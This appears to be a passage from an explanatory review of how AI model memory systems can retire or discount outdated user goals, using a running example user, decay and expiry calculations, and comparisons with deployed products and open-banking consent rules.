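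*MoM* (2026), short for "Memory of Memory", argues against overwriting because a mistaken update cannot be undone. In its example, a runner's best time for five kilometres is 27:12 in an early message and 25:50 in a later passing remark. MoM shows the model only the current value, but stores the old one with a note of where it came from and what replaced it. If the later remark turns out to be wrong, the system can restore 27:12. When two messages conflict and nothing indicates which should take priority, the system keeps both until a later message settles it.

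These recommendations are easy to reconcile. The problem reported in *When Does Memory Help?* arises when the model reads old and new values together, and a system can prevent that without deleting the old value. Old goals are worth keeping because people sometimes return to them and an assistant may retire one by mistake.

Overwriting can also lose small pieces of evidence that matter later. *AMBER* (2026) compared two kinds of memory in agents that carry out tasks on websites, one that rewrote its notes at each step and one that only added to them. After a website had rejected an action, the rewritten notes still mentioned the rejection in 25.6% of runs after two steps and in 0.8% after five. Agents with rewritten notes repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 for those that only added notes. An assistant could similarly lose the record that Ruth turned down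 a management course in August. That record could matter because three refusals together might prove that she had dropped the goal, though one would not.

How much to keep also depends on what the user meant. *HabitusMem* (2026) separates three messages that a simple system might treat alike:

| Kind of message | What Ruth might say | What should happen to the promotion entry |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | "I never wanted to be a manager. That was my sister." | The assistant should record that it was never true |
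| Change in what she wants | "I don't want to be a manager any more." | The goal ends, and the entry becomes history |
| Request to stop using it | "Please don't bring up the promotion." | The goal may still hold, but the assistant should not mention it |

Deleting the entry would satisfy Ruth for the moment in all three cases. In the last case, though, if the assistant also deleted the request, it could save the goal again the next time she mentioned her career, and then bring it up.

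Some remarks are too uncertain to act on at once. *Reliable Agent Memory through Fine-Grained Transactions* (2026) keeps such claims separate from both accepted facts and history. If Ruth said after a bad week that management might not be for her, such a system could hold the remark as pending and keep the promotion entry active until she said more.

### When old entries do more harm than having no memory

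An append-only memory keeps everything and lets the model see all of it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report in *TEPA* that such a memory can be worse than none. In their main test, a program chose tools for 160 tasks, and the right choice changed without notice for one block of 40. During that block, the program succeeded on 21.0% of tasks with append-only memory, 30.9% with no memory, and 95% with TEPA, the system they propose.

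The program followed fixed rules and involved no language model, so the test shows what happens when a system obeys an outdated record, but not how often a model would obey one. Overwriting also scored 21.0%, because the program stored a tool only after a success. Once the old tool stopped working, the program kept trying it and failing, so it never had a success with which to replace the record. The result therefore supports learning from failure more than it supports overwriting.

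TEPA does learn from failure. It counts how often experience has confirmed or contradicted each entry and estimates how reliable the entry is:

> reliability = (confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + contradictions + 2)

An entry leaves active use if this figure falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under that rule alone, an entry with ten confirmations would stay active after 24 contradictions. A second rule therefore retires an entry when its recent success rate, based on at least three outcomes, drops below 0.34. TEPA archives retired entries and can restore them. It failed only about two of the 40 tasks after the change, mostly at the start, before it had enough evidence.

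Zhou and colleagues also tested changes in simulated users' preferences. After the preferences reversed, append-only memory scored 13.8%, the no-memory baseline 83.7% and the best version of TEPA 87.2%. The baseline probably did so well because the user's recent feedback was enough to find the right answer. Over the whole test, the best version of TEPA scored 91.0%, about the same as the baseline. (The paper in one place gives 83.7% as the baseline's overall score, but its other figures imply about 91%.) The test could therefore show harm from memory but almost no benefit, since it didn't focus on cases where the current conversation doesn't reveal what the user wants, which is when assistants need memory most.

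Zhou and colleagues did use a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, in one test, where it answered questions about facts that later statements had replaced. It got 58.3% right with append-only memory and 89.0% with either overwriting or TEPA, so simple replacement worked as well as TEPA's more elaborate rules when the new fact was stated outright. On a much longer version of the test, which used at most 100 questions, the model got nothing right with TEPA and 35.0% with append-only memory.

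TEPA was also given a label for what each piece of evidence was about, and it compared only entries with the same label. A question about a baby and an entry about a promotion would have different labels, so TEPA would not connect them. TEPA would also need to know what counts as a failure for a goal. Ruth might ignore ten suggestions about management courses because she is tired, and still want the job.

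### ChatGPT's memory and other deployed systems

OpenAI says that ChatGPT's 2024 saved memories depended on strong cues such as "remember" and tend to become incorrect or irrelevant over time. The 2025 background synthesis helped offset this, but the company now says that this first version was never good enough to work alone. OpenAI launched a redesigned version on 4 June 2026, the date of Bonifacic's report *ChatGPT's Memory Is Getting Better, Especially If You're On The Free Tier* (2026).

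ChatGPT's redesigned memory rewrites a planned trip to Singapore as a past one once the date has gone by. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for takeaway after coming home. With a stale memory, ChatGPT recommends restaurants in Singapore, but with the updated memory it recommends places near the user's home in California. Users can also read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it and say which topics it should raise.

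OpenAI tested all three versions with prompts whose right answer changes over time, and reports a "substantial lift" from background synthesis. AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul* reports that the original memory was only 9.4% accurate on time-sensitive questions. Staleness may not be the only reason, because saved memories missed much of what users said without a strong cue, so ChatGPT may often have had no relevant entry. The two accounts of the test also differ. AI Tool Briefing describes questions such as "what project am I working on right now?", which can't be answered just by knowing the date, whereas OpenAI's examples are a trip and a birthday party.

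The difference matters for standing goals, which, unlike a trip, have no end date to prompt a rewrite. Background synthesis could revise "User wants to eat less meat" if the user started asking for steak recipes, but it would have to distinguish dropping the goal from cooking for guests or having a bad week. A high score on trips and parties would not show that it makes this distinction well.

Claude's earlier memory used daily summaries, each of which could drop outdated goals but could also lose useful information. Google acknowledges that Gemini can miss even a major change, such as the end of a relationship.

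Companies describe their deployed systems more often than independent researchers check them. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the stored memories of two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. Hermes still held outdated values after a revision in 27% to 47% of cases. When a proposal applied only within certain limits, OpenJarvis stored the proposal but kept the limits in only 4% to 11% of cases. If a user told such an agent that she wanted to avoid work topics during her leave, it might keep avoiding them even after she returned.

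Mistakes like these do more harm when an agent acts on its memory instead of only giving advice. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes an agent that stores a friend's payment address, reuses it later without checking and sends the money to a stranger. An agent with an outdated entry about Ruth's promotion could enrol her in a management course and pay the fee. If she has not mentioned work since January, even CUPMEM would have only the birth as evidence that the entry was outdated.

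## Treating older entries as weaker evidence

When a user says nothing more about a goal, her assistant still has the entry's date. An entry from January is weaker evidence of what Ruth wants in December than of what she wanted in February, and a system can calculate how much weaker given a few assumptions.

### How the probability falls with age

The calculation goes back to 1980s research on planning. *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning* (Dean and Kanazawa, 2013), a version of which was presented in 1988, uses the example of a robot foreman that loads trucks at a factory and has to predict whether a truck at the dock will still be there later. Most planning programs assumed that a fact stayed true until something made it false. Dean and Kanazawa objected that nobody can predict most of the causes. A commuter who leaves his newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it won't be there on his next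 journey, but he can't say who will take it or when. Similarly, an assistant may be fairly sure that a user's goal won't last without knowing what will end it or when.

They replaced the assumption with a probability that falls over time. In the simplest version, people drop goals of one kind at a constant rate *r*. The persistence probability after time *t*, and the half-life, are then:

> p(t) = e^(−rt)
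>
> half-life = ln 2 / r, or about 0.69 / r

Suppose that goals like Ruth's promotion have a half-life of 12 months, a figure invented for illustration. The rate is then about 0.058 a month, and the persistence probability is 0.71 after six months, 0.50 after a year and 0.35 after eighteen months.

### Updating on silence, mentions and events

By July, Ruth has also had six months in which to bring up the promotion. Suppose that a user who still wants one would mention it in that time with probability 0.6, and a user who has dropped the idea would mention it with probability 0.1. The probabilities of silence are then 0.4 and 0.9. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

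> p(still holds, given silence) = (0.71 × 0.4) / (0.71 × 0.4 + 0.29 × 0.9) ≈ 0.52

The calculation is easier with odds. A probability of 0.71 is odds of about 2.4 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing it if Ruth still has the goal, divided by the probability of seeing it if she doesn't. The probabilities in the table are again invented.

| What the assistant observes by July | Probability if she still wants it | Probability if she has dropped it | Odds multiplied by | 0.71 becomes |
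|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention in six months | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| A passing mention | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.94 |
| She turns down a management course | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| She turns down three courses | 0.008 | 0.216 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The last row treats the refusals as independent. If all three courses fell on a day when Ruth has no childcare, her three refusals are only slightly stronger evidence than one. If she says outright that she still wants the job, the assistant can put the probability back near 1 and count elapsed time from that day.

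Some systems use a fixed rule instead of calculating how much to lower confidence in an older entry. *Belief Memory* (2026) stores a probability with each conclusion and cuts it to 0.25 whenever new evidence supports a different conclusion about the same attribute. This rule is simple, but it means an offhand remark lowers the probability as much as a resignation letter does.

Rosen, Mason and Leonard's *Towards Lifelong Feature-Based Semi-Static Mapping* applies the full calculation to robot mapping, where people may have moved objects since the robot mapped them. The method combines a survival curve with the probability of missing an object that is there and the probability of detecting one that has gone. In Ruth's case those two probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. But the robot looks at the spot where the object should be, so failing to see it is evidence that it has gone. An assistant can't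 check a goal this way. If Ruth used hers only twice in six months, both times for help with a tax form, she would almost certainly not have mentioned the goal whether or not she still had it, and the probability should stay at 0.71. *ERRAND* (2026) describes the same difficulty for agents that work from a set of notes, because an agent gathers no evidence about knowledge that its tasks never involve.

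A life event changes the rate. Suppose the birth doubles the rate at which Ruth drops career goals for three months. Those three months count as six, so by September the entry has effectively aged eleven months instead of eight, and its probability is 0.53 instead of 0.63. The higher rate applies to all her career goals, but the size of the increase is a guess.

Dean and Kanazawa warned that a model with both a decay rate and separate adjustments for life events tends to count the same effect twice, because the ordinary rate already includes goals dropped by people who had children or lost their jobs. If life events cause half of all dropped goals, an assistant should halve the rate when it knows that its user has had no such event. The probability that the user still has the goal after six months is then 0.84 instead of 0.71.

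### Why a constant rate is often wrong

If goals end at a constant rate, a goal that someone has held for ten years is exactly as likely to end next month as one she adopted last week. That seems wrong, and *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) explains why it can be, even if no single goal becomes less likely to end as it ages. The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time, such as books in print, to last longer still. Ord shows that it arises whenever the rate is constant but unknown, because things with high rates disappear early and whatever remains is likely to have a low one.

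For a mixture of short-lived and durable goals, where *w* is the share that are short-lived, the formula is:

> p(t) = w × e^(−r₁t) + (1 − w) × e^(−r₂t)

Suppose half the users who say they want a promotion have a passing wish, with a half-life of three months, and the other half have a lasting goal, with a half-life of five years.

| Months since the user stated the goal | Constant rate, 12-month half-life | Mixture |
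|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 18 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 36 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

If the mixture is right, an assistant using the constant rate trusts new entries too much and old ones too little. The difference is larger when a user confirms a goal. If Ruth says after a year that she still wants the promotion, there is a 93% chance that her goal is the durable kind, and an 89% chance that it will last another six months. A new goal has a 59% chance of lasting six months. Under a constant rate, both chances would be 71%.

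Only a confirmation has this effect. An entry can stay in memory for three years even if the goal ended in the first month. Ord makes the related point that the change is in the observer, not the object. If Ruth confirms her ambition after a year, her assistant has learned which kind of ambition it was, but the passing of time hasn't made the ambition stronger.

Goals with deadlines also don't fit a constant rate. Some runners give up on a marathon during the summer, but for everyone else the goal ends on race day. Jiang and colleagues, whose benchmark follows people's interests on social media, separate lasting preferences from short-term ones tied to a trip, an event or a purchase. When a goal has a deadline, the time left matters more than the entry's age. A curve based on age would have Ruth's marathon entry fading in September, when she most needs the training plan. *Fortunate Recall*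 (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) avoids this by giving a deadline more weight as it approaches and removing it once it has passed.

Other designs change the shape of the curve. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) discusses a formula that can make an entry's weight fall quickly at first and slowly later, or the reverse. *FadeMem* (2026) uses the first pattern for its long-term store and the second for its short-term store. Both draw on research into how people forget. Human forgetting is a doubtful model for goals, because people can stop wanting something and still remember that they wanted it. Ruth, for example, will probably remember that she once wanted to be a manager.

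It is also hard to tell from an entry's wording how fast it should age. In *Some Memories Must Fade*, Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026) built 909 simulated user histories, each covering about two to four years, and found that a fact's content could explain at most 36% of the variation in how stable it was. The same kind of fact was lasting for one user and temporary for another. A language model wrote the histories, so the figure may not hold for real users, but they surely differ too. A system that gives "wants to learn Welsh" the same half-life for everybody will be wrong about many of them.

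### Old ratings in recommender systems

Recommender systems had this problem well before assistants did. *Time Weight Collaborative Filtering* (Ding and Li, 2005) gives the example of a man who gave a thriller five stars three years ago, has since lost interest in thrillers, and gave another one two stars last month. Ding and Li's system multiplied each rating's influence by a weight that fell exponentially with the rating's age. It chose a separate decay rate for each user and each group of similar items by hiding some ratings and testing which rate predicted them best. (The paper calls its decay parameter a half-life, but the weight falls to 37% in that time, not 50%.) Ding and Li reported substantially better predictions.

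Koren (2009), in *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, found the opposite on more than 100 million Netflix ratings. He tried a range of decay rates, and predictions improved as the decay became gentler and were best with no decay at all. People's tastes changed over the years, but they kept many of their old preferences, and old ratings also helped to reveal which films appeal to the same people. Koren therefore kept every rating at full strength and fit a model in which each user's tastes vary over time.

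The result only partly applies to stored goals. A film recommender combines many ratings, so an old one usually adds something, whereas Ruth's assistant has a single entry about her promotion and has to decide whether to act on it. It also can't learn much about her ambitions from other users' entries unless the company pools them. Still, Koren's finding that old tastes largely persist is a reason to avoid the very short half-lives that the newer memory systems tend to have.

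### Ranking an entry lower and believing it less

Most of these newer systems use age to decide which entries the model sees. In *Generative Agents* (2023), language models played characters in a simulated world. Each memory had a recency score that fell by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the system last retrieved the memory, so it halved about every six game days. The system rescaled this score to between 0 and 1, added it to scores for importance and relevance, and gave the model the memories with the highest totals.

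Such a score only ranks a memory against competing entries and doesn't measure whether it is still true. If the promotion entry is the only one Ruth's assistant has about her career, it will come first however old it is, and the model will treat it as current. A probability of 0.35 that the entry is still true would at least give the model a reason to hedge.

Mullick and Tüzün's system gives facts about a person's identity, including her employer, a half-life of 19 days. Projects get 12 days and preferences 6. These half-lives seem to help as weights in a ranking, though they would be absurd as estimates of whether a fact is still true, since they would imply an even chance that a user had changed jobs within three weeks. In one version of the system, removing the category-specific decay lowered the pass rate on the researchers' own benchmark from 73% to 66% and doubled the rate of stale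 results from 8% to 16%.

However, for ten of the eleven categories, Mullick and Tüzün could divide or multiply the decay rate by four and still retrieve nearly the same facts. The estimated probability that a user still has a goal is far more sensitive to the rate. Changing a 12-month half-life to 3 or 48 months moves that probability at six months from 0.71 to 0.25 or 0.92. A decay formula's success at ranking is therefore not evidence of how long people keep their goals.

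Age has limits even for ranking entries. Mullick and Tüzün prove that no rule using only an entry's age and its similarity to the question can always find the current fact. Suppose Ruth says in January that she wants to be a manager and in July that she wants to be a technical specialist. She may now want the specialist job instead of the promotion, or she may want both. The ages and similarities are the same in either case, but the correct ranking differs, so the rule must get one case wrong. It would need a record of whether the July entry replaced the January one. In a further test, a simplified version of their system with no decay, which only replaced, expired and retracted facts, got about as many answers right as the full system, but the full system made things up half as often (12% of questions against 24%).

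Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, found that adding decay to their ranking formula lowered the share of answers the system could reach by 5.3 points. They kept decay only to decide when to move a fact from the working store to an archive, which the system still searches.

The system measures age in turns of conversation, which works for managing storage but not for judging whether a goal is still current. It archives an entry about current circumstances after 46 turns without retrieving it. Ruth could reach that limit in one afternoon of working on a spreadsheet with the assistant. If she then went on leave and didn't use the assistant for three months, her entries would not age at all, although her plans might have changed completely.

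The choice of when to restart an entry's decay can do more damage. In *Generative Agents*, and in Edogun and colleagues' system, a memory becomes fresh again each time the system retrieves it. In Edogun and colleagues' system, ten retrievals also slow the decay so much that an entry lasts 206 turns. If Ruth's assistant looks up the promotion every time she asks about work, the entry stays strong even if she ignores every suggestion that follows. Hu and colleagues list retrieval activity as a standard basis for forgetting, alongside age and importance. It is a sensible guide to which entries to keep at hand, but retrieving an entry adds no new evidence from the user.

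Fewer systems lower their confidence in an entry as it ages. *Springdrift* (2026) halves its confidence in a stored fact every 30 days by default. It calculates the reduction when it reads the fact and leaves the stored figure unchanged. In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) use half-lives of about 69, 7 and 1.4 days for stable, contextual and passing preferences, counted from the last time something supported the entry. They chose the rates that worked best on simulated conversations of 12 to 20 turns. When they let the system learn the rates instead, all three moved towards one value and the system accepted fewer genuine changes.

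*Zengram-Lite* (2026) separates a fact's importance, which falls over time, from the confidence in it, which changes only when the fact is confirmed or contradicted. That protects facts that don't expire, but a three-year-old goal that nobody has confirmed would keep its full confidence. *PreCoMem* (2026) gives less weight over time to its guesses about the user, but exempts events the user stated explicitly. This exemption makes sense for events but wouldn't for goals, because Ruth's clear statement in January is excellent evidence of what she wanted then, but no better than a good guess about what she wants in December.

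| System | What falls with time | Time counted from | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative Agents* | Place in the ranking | Last retrieval | About 6 days of game time |
| Mullick and Tüzün | Place in the ranking | Creation of the entry | 4 to 19 days, by category |
| Edogun and colleagues | Place in the working store | Last retrieval | 14 turns for current circumstances, 1 turn for passing states, no decay for core facts |
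| *Zengram-Lite* | Importance | Last time the system applied decay | Chosen by the developer |
| *Springdrift* | Confidence | Age of the fact | 30 days by default |
| Hossain and colleagues | Confidence | Last supporting evidence | 1.4, 7 or 69 days |
| *ERRAND* | Belief that the fact still holds | Last observation | Set for each fact |

Favouring recent statements also makes a memory system more likely to adopt false changes of preference, which come from sarcasm, typing errors and weak hints. Hossain and colleagues tested such a system, and it adopted 85.7% of users' real changes and 41.2% of the false ones. A model that read the full history adopted 73.4% of the real changes and 31.5% of the false ones.

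### An allergy, a vegetable garden and a diet

Ruth's peanut allergy is a simple example of an entry that shouldn't fade with age. Under *Springdrift*'s default, the entry would keep only about one two-thousandth of its confidence from January to December. The persistence model can avoid this by setting the rate at or near zero, so that silence has almost no effect. With the figures used for the promotion, six months of silence would lower the assistant's confidence in the allergy from 99% to 98%. Edogun and colleagues set the rate to zero for core facts, arguing that a statement about who someone is shouldn't expire because nobody has mentioned it. The system still has to recognise such a fact, and would let the allergy fade if it filed "avoids peanuts" under preferences.

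An assistant can misjudge a seasonal goal if it treats silence the same way all year. Suppose a user says every spring that she wants to grow her own vegetables. Between October and March she will say nothing about it whether she plans to garden again or has given up, so her silence shouldn't change the assistant's estimate of whether she still has the goal. Silence in April and May is far stronger evidence that she has given up. The assistant therefore needs to account for how likely she is to mention the goal at different times of year. Bae (2026), in *MEMOIR*, reports a similar weakness in a recommender system that expects a shopper's tastes to keep moving in one direction. Someone who alternates between summer and winter clothes breaks that assumption.

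The basic formula also sends every old goal towards zero, as if nobody ever came back to one. *ERRAND* allows for facts that become true again by letting belief settle at a long-run level. Rewritten for goals, with *b* as the share of the time that people like this user have the goal, and *k* as the speed at which the old entry loses its value, its equation becomes:

> p(t) = b + (1 − b) × e^(−kt)

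For someone who takes up running every few years, *b* might be 0.3. Even a very old entry about running would then leave a 30% chance that she is interested now, which is probably much higher than the chance for a user who never mentioned it.

The hardest case is a goal that the user pursues without talking about it. Someone who decides to eat less meat may ask for recipes for two months and then stop because she has learned to cook them. Suppose she would mention the goal in the next six months with probability 0.15 if she kept to it and 0.1 if she gave up. Six months of silence then lowers the probability that she still has the goal only from 0.71 to 0.70. An assistant that applied the promotion's figures would lower it to 0.52, and to 0.20 after a full year of silence, even though she was still eating less meat. The assistant can't correct the figures from its own records, because users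 who quietly keep a goal look the same there as users who have dropped it. It can even cause the silence, since a user who gets vegetarian suggestions without asking has no reason to bring the subject up.

### The ten most recent messages

Li and colleagues tested five models on HorizonBench's 2,484 questions about preferences that had changed, replacing each user's history with the ten most recent turns of conversation. The test may seem to settle whether discounting older entries works.

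| Model | Full history | Ten most recent turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.1% | 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o | 24.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.3% | 14.1% |

Every model did worse with only the latest ten turns. This is good evidence against a memory that keeps only the latest messages, but the result was almost inevitable. A typical history has about 4,300 turns in some 150 conversations, so ten turns are less than half of a typical conversation. The benchmark also tests a preference only when the user hasn't expressed it for at least 30 days, so the ten turns should contain no statement of the old or new preference, and would include the life event only by chance. Claude Opus 4.5 still scored 42.8%, which suggests that much of its score came from the answer options rather than from anything it remembered.

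Discounting, unlike cutting off, would keep the old messages and indicate how much the model should trust them. Li and colleagues didn't test it, but it probably wouldn't have helped much on these questions. The histories cover six months, so with a 12-month half-life even the oldest statement would have a probability of about 0.71 of still being true, and age alone would never lead a model to conclude that a preference had changed. Only the life event could do that, by raising the decay rate for the preferences it affects, which the model would first have to identify.

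## Giving stored goals an expiry date

Whether an assistant should act on a stored goal depends on both the persistence probability and how bad each possible mistake would be. If there is a 50% chance that Ruth still wants to be a manager, the assistant could make a mistake by mentioning a management course when she no longer wants the job, or by leaving it out when she does. Once designers have put figures on how bad these mistakes are, they can work out in advance when the assistant should stop using the entry.

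### Working out the date

Each time the promotion entry is relevant, the assistant can go wrong in two ways. It can act on the entry when Ruth has dropped the goal, which gives her advice she doesn't want, at a cost of W. Or it can ignore the entry when she still has the goal, so that she misses advice she would have wanted, at a cost of M. With p as the persistence probability:

> expected cost of acting on the entry = (1 − p) × W
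>
> expected cost of ignoring it = p × M

Acting is cheaper as long as p is greater than W / (W + M). If people drop goals of this kind at a constant rate, p falls to that threshold after:

> time to expiry = half-life × log₂(1 + M / W)

The logarithm is the number of times p has to halve, starting from 1, to reach the threshold.

Assume again the invented half-life of 12 months. If missing a job opening would be twice as bad for Ruth as an unwanted suggestion, W is 1 and M is 2, so the threshold is one third and the entry should expire after about 19 months. If the unwanted suggestion were twice as bad as the missed opening, the threshold would be two thirds and the entry should expire after about seven months. If they were equally bad, the entry should expire after one half-life, or 12 months.

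How harmful a mistake is depends on what the assistant does with the entry. An agent that enrols Ruth in a course and pays the fee could make a mistake ten times as bad as a missed opportunity. A single expiry date per entry doesn't work here, because the agent should stop enrolling her after about seven weeks but could go on suggesting courses for much longer.

The half-life is the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured it for specific goals, and the time until a goal expires is proportional to it.

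| Assumed half-life | Expiry if neglect is twice as bad (W = 1, M = 2) | Expiry if unwanted advice is twice as bad (W = 2, M = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |
| 6 months | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 12 months | 19 months | 7 months |
| 24 months | 38 months | 14 months |
| 48 months | 76 months | 28 months |
| Half the users 3 months, half 5 years | 35 months | 4.2 months |

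Expiry dates also depend on the shape of the curve. The mixture in the last row has nearly the same persistence probability after a year as the 12-month half-life (0.47 against 0.50), but its expiry dates are very different.

A small error in the expiry date does little harm. At 18 months, a month before the entry should expire, acting on it has an expected loss of 0.65 and ignoring it 0.71. Large errors do more harm. If a designer assumed a half-life of 3 months and the true one was 12, the entry would expire after 4.8 months, when there was a 76% chance that Ruth still wanted the promotion. The expected loss from ignoring it would then be about six times that from acting on it.

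A date set in January also doesn't reflect what the assistant learns afterwards. With the figures used earlier for Ruth's silence, the probability would fall to 0.20 after a year without a mention, well below the threshold of one third. A system that keeps updating its estimate can compare it with the threshold whenever the entry comes up, so it doesn't need an expiry date. For systems that store no probability, an expiry date is a simple substitute.

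### What can happen to an expired entry

Expiry need not mean deletion. A designer has at least four options, and each leaves different errors:

| On the expiry date, the assistant | If the user has dropped the goal | If she still has it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the entry | The unwanted advice stops, but the history is lost | She has to notice the loss and state the goal again |
| Archives it | The unwanted advice stops and the history survives | The advice stops until someone restores the entry |
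| Uses it only when she raises the subject | She may still get outdated advice when she asks about her career | She misses suggestions she didn't ask for, but gets help when she asks |
| Asks her about it | She answers one question about something she has left behind | She answers one question and the advice continues |

A milder consequence of expiry can sensibly take effect earlier. Suppose Ruth would still get help with her promotion whenever she asked, and this halved the harm of a mistaken expiry from 2 to 1. With W still at 1, the date would move from 19 months to 12. An assistant could therefore stop bringing up the promotion after a year, archive the entry later, and delete it only if Ruth asked.

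Medical ethics has a similar proposal for advance directives, in which people refuse treatment in case they later become unable to decide. Wilkinson (2023), in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*, imagines a man who refused resuscitation in his twenties because he was making decisions by rolling dice. He gave up the dice long ago but never revisited the directive, and at 50 he collapses at a party. Wilkinson suggests that a directive could stop being binding if it goes too long without a formal review. Doctors would still consider it as a record of what the patient once thought, much as they consider the family's views.

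Wilkinson's argument relies on a disputed theory of personal identity, in which a person's distant future self is in some ways like someone else. But the case for treating an old goal as background information assumes only that people sometimes change their minds.

### Who should choose the date

Often only the user knows when a goal will end, for example because she knows the date of her race or is dieting only for Lent. But she can set an expiry date only if she knows that the assistant is saving the goal, and most ChatGPT entries seem to be saved without the user asking. She may also set the date too late, since the end-of-history illusion and projection bias both suggest that people expect their present wishes to last. If she says she'll want a promotion for two years, but the half-life of that goal is 12 months, there is a 25% chance that she will still want it at the end. It would be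 sensible to treat her date as the latest expiry date and let the assistant stop using the goal earlier.

A default expiry date for each kind of entry takes no effort from the user, but it will often be wrong, because the same kind of goal lasts much longer for some people than for others.

A language model could estimate an expiry date for each entry from the conversation. A phrase like "before the wedding" would help, but for most standing goals the date would be a guess. A tutorial from Mem0, one of the memory systems tested on STALE, shows how a plausible guess can mislead. In its example, Max, who uses an AI running coach, wants to run a marathon and has hurt his ankle. The ankle entry expires after two weeks, when the injury should have healed, but the marathon is treated as a long-term goal with no expiry date.

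It would be safer the other way round. A marathon has a known date, while an ankle may take longer than two weeks to heal. Forgetting the injury too early could also do far more harm than remembering it too long, which would mean a few easy sessions for Max. If forgetting too early were nine times as bad, the coach should keep the entry until there was a 90% chance that the ankle had healed.

An expiry date just after the race works well for Ruth's marathon. It won't help if she gives up in August, but it limits how long the entry can mislead. No date is right for her peanut allergy, because it is a mistake to assume that the allergy fades at all. Suppose a system filed the allergy as a preference with a 12-month half-life but treated forgetting it as a thousand times as bad as remembering it needlessly. The formula would keep the entry for about ten years, and then the assistant could start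 suggesting dishes that contain peanuts.

### Expiry settings in current software

Developers who use Mem0 can give any entry an expiry date. According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, searches skip the entry after that date, but it stays in storage and comes back if the developer clears the date. Mem0's *Highlights* (2026) dates the latest version of these controls to June 2026. By default, entries have no date and never expire. Entries whose date the system can't read don't expire either. Both rules protect lasting facts such as an allergy, but they also keep every undated goal indefinitely.

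Mem0 counts days in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). If a user in California is planning a party for a Saturday in July and the entry expires that day, it will disappear at 5 p.m. local time, perhaps before the party starts. Setting the expiry date one day later would avoid the problem.

Google Cloud's Memory Bank, a service for developers of AI agents, deletes expired entries. *Set up Memory Bank* explains that entries don't expire unless the developer sets an expiry date or a lifetime for them. If the developer sets one lifetime for all operations, every update to an entry restarts its lifetime. The system could therefore keep Ruth's promotion entry for another full lifetime after adding a detail to it, even if she hadn't said she still wanted the job. Developers can avoid this by setting a lifetime only for new entries. *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions* describes a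 48-hour period for recovering an entry deleted by accident, which is too short for a user who first notices a missing goal three months later.

OpenSearch, a search platform that can store memories for AI agents, also deletes memories a set time after their last update. Its limits apply to broad types of memory, such as "sessions" and "long-term". A developer who set a 90-day limit on long-term memory to clear out old projects would also delete records of allergies. Developers can also cap the number of entries, which makes how long a goal lasts depend partly on how much else the user says.

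Consumer assistants mostly have retention settings, which serve a different purpose from expiry dates for goals. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, though users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn deletion off. Google says on its safety site that the reason is privacy, and the default is close to the 19 months calculated for Ruth only by coincidence. The same period applies to a question about socks and to a ten-year ambition. ChatGPT's saved memories have no such limit.

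### Bank connections that lapse unless renewed

Regulators have more experience than AI companies with permissions that expire. Budgeting apps, for example, read customers' bank accounts with their consent. European rules originally required the bank to check a customer's identity when an app first read her account and at least every 90 days after that. If she didn't complete the check, the app lost access.

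The European Banking Authority (EBA) said the check was repeated mainly for security. In its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022), it decided to extend the interval to 180 days because frequent checks caused friction for customers and harmed the apps. Some respondents to its consultation wanted to keep the interval at 90 days to limit fraud, while others wanted a year or more, or no renewal at all.

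A US rule is closer in purpose to an expiry date for goals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Personal Financial Data Rights Final Rule* (2024) let an app access a customer's financial data for only one year unless the customer authorised it again. The CFPB accepted that this would add friction but wanted consumers to "periodically confirm their previous choices", including whether they still wanted the service. It has since reopened several questions about the rule, according to its *Personal Financial Data Rights*.

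Most of the evidence on the effects of lapsing comes from the industry. Ghela Boskovich of the Financial Data and Technology Association, which lobbies for these apps, reports its 2020 figures in The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90-day reauthentication*. Firms lost 13% to 65% of their customers at the 90-day check. At one firm, 32.7% of users did not renew, but more than half of those logged in to the app later. Of the users who renewed, only 40% did so on time, and the others had to set up the service again.

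Those figures allow a rough count for that firm:

| What users did | Share of all users |
|---|---|
| Renewed on time | About 27% |
| Renewed late | About 40% |
| Logged in later but did not renew | More than 16% |
| Neither renewed nor logged in | Less than 17% |

Only the people in the last row had clearly lost interest. For each of them, the lapse interrupted or ended the service for at least three people who apparently still wanted it. The figures come from one firm, chosen by a group that wanted the rule changed, and some people may have logged in just to close their accounts. Renewal was also difficult because customers had to go through their bank, whose systems sometimes failed. Asking users to confirm a goal with a single tap would surely lose fewer people.

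App companies and their trade groups told the CFPB that people would fail to renew services they wanted, but the agency replied that they had given no evidence. Boskovich's figures are some evidence, although they concern a shorter interval and a more awkward check.

From 2021, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) let banks stop repeating the identity check, but apps still had to confirm the customer's consent every three months. Finextra's *FCA boosts open banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement* quotes the regulator as wanting to protect people from "unwittingly sharing data" while reducing friction. In its *Regulator Assessment* (2021), the FCA acknowledged that it had no data to predict how many more customers the apps would keep.

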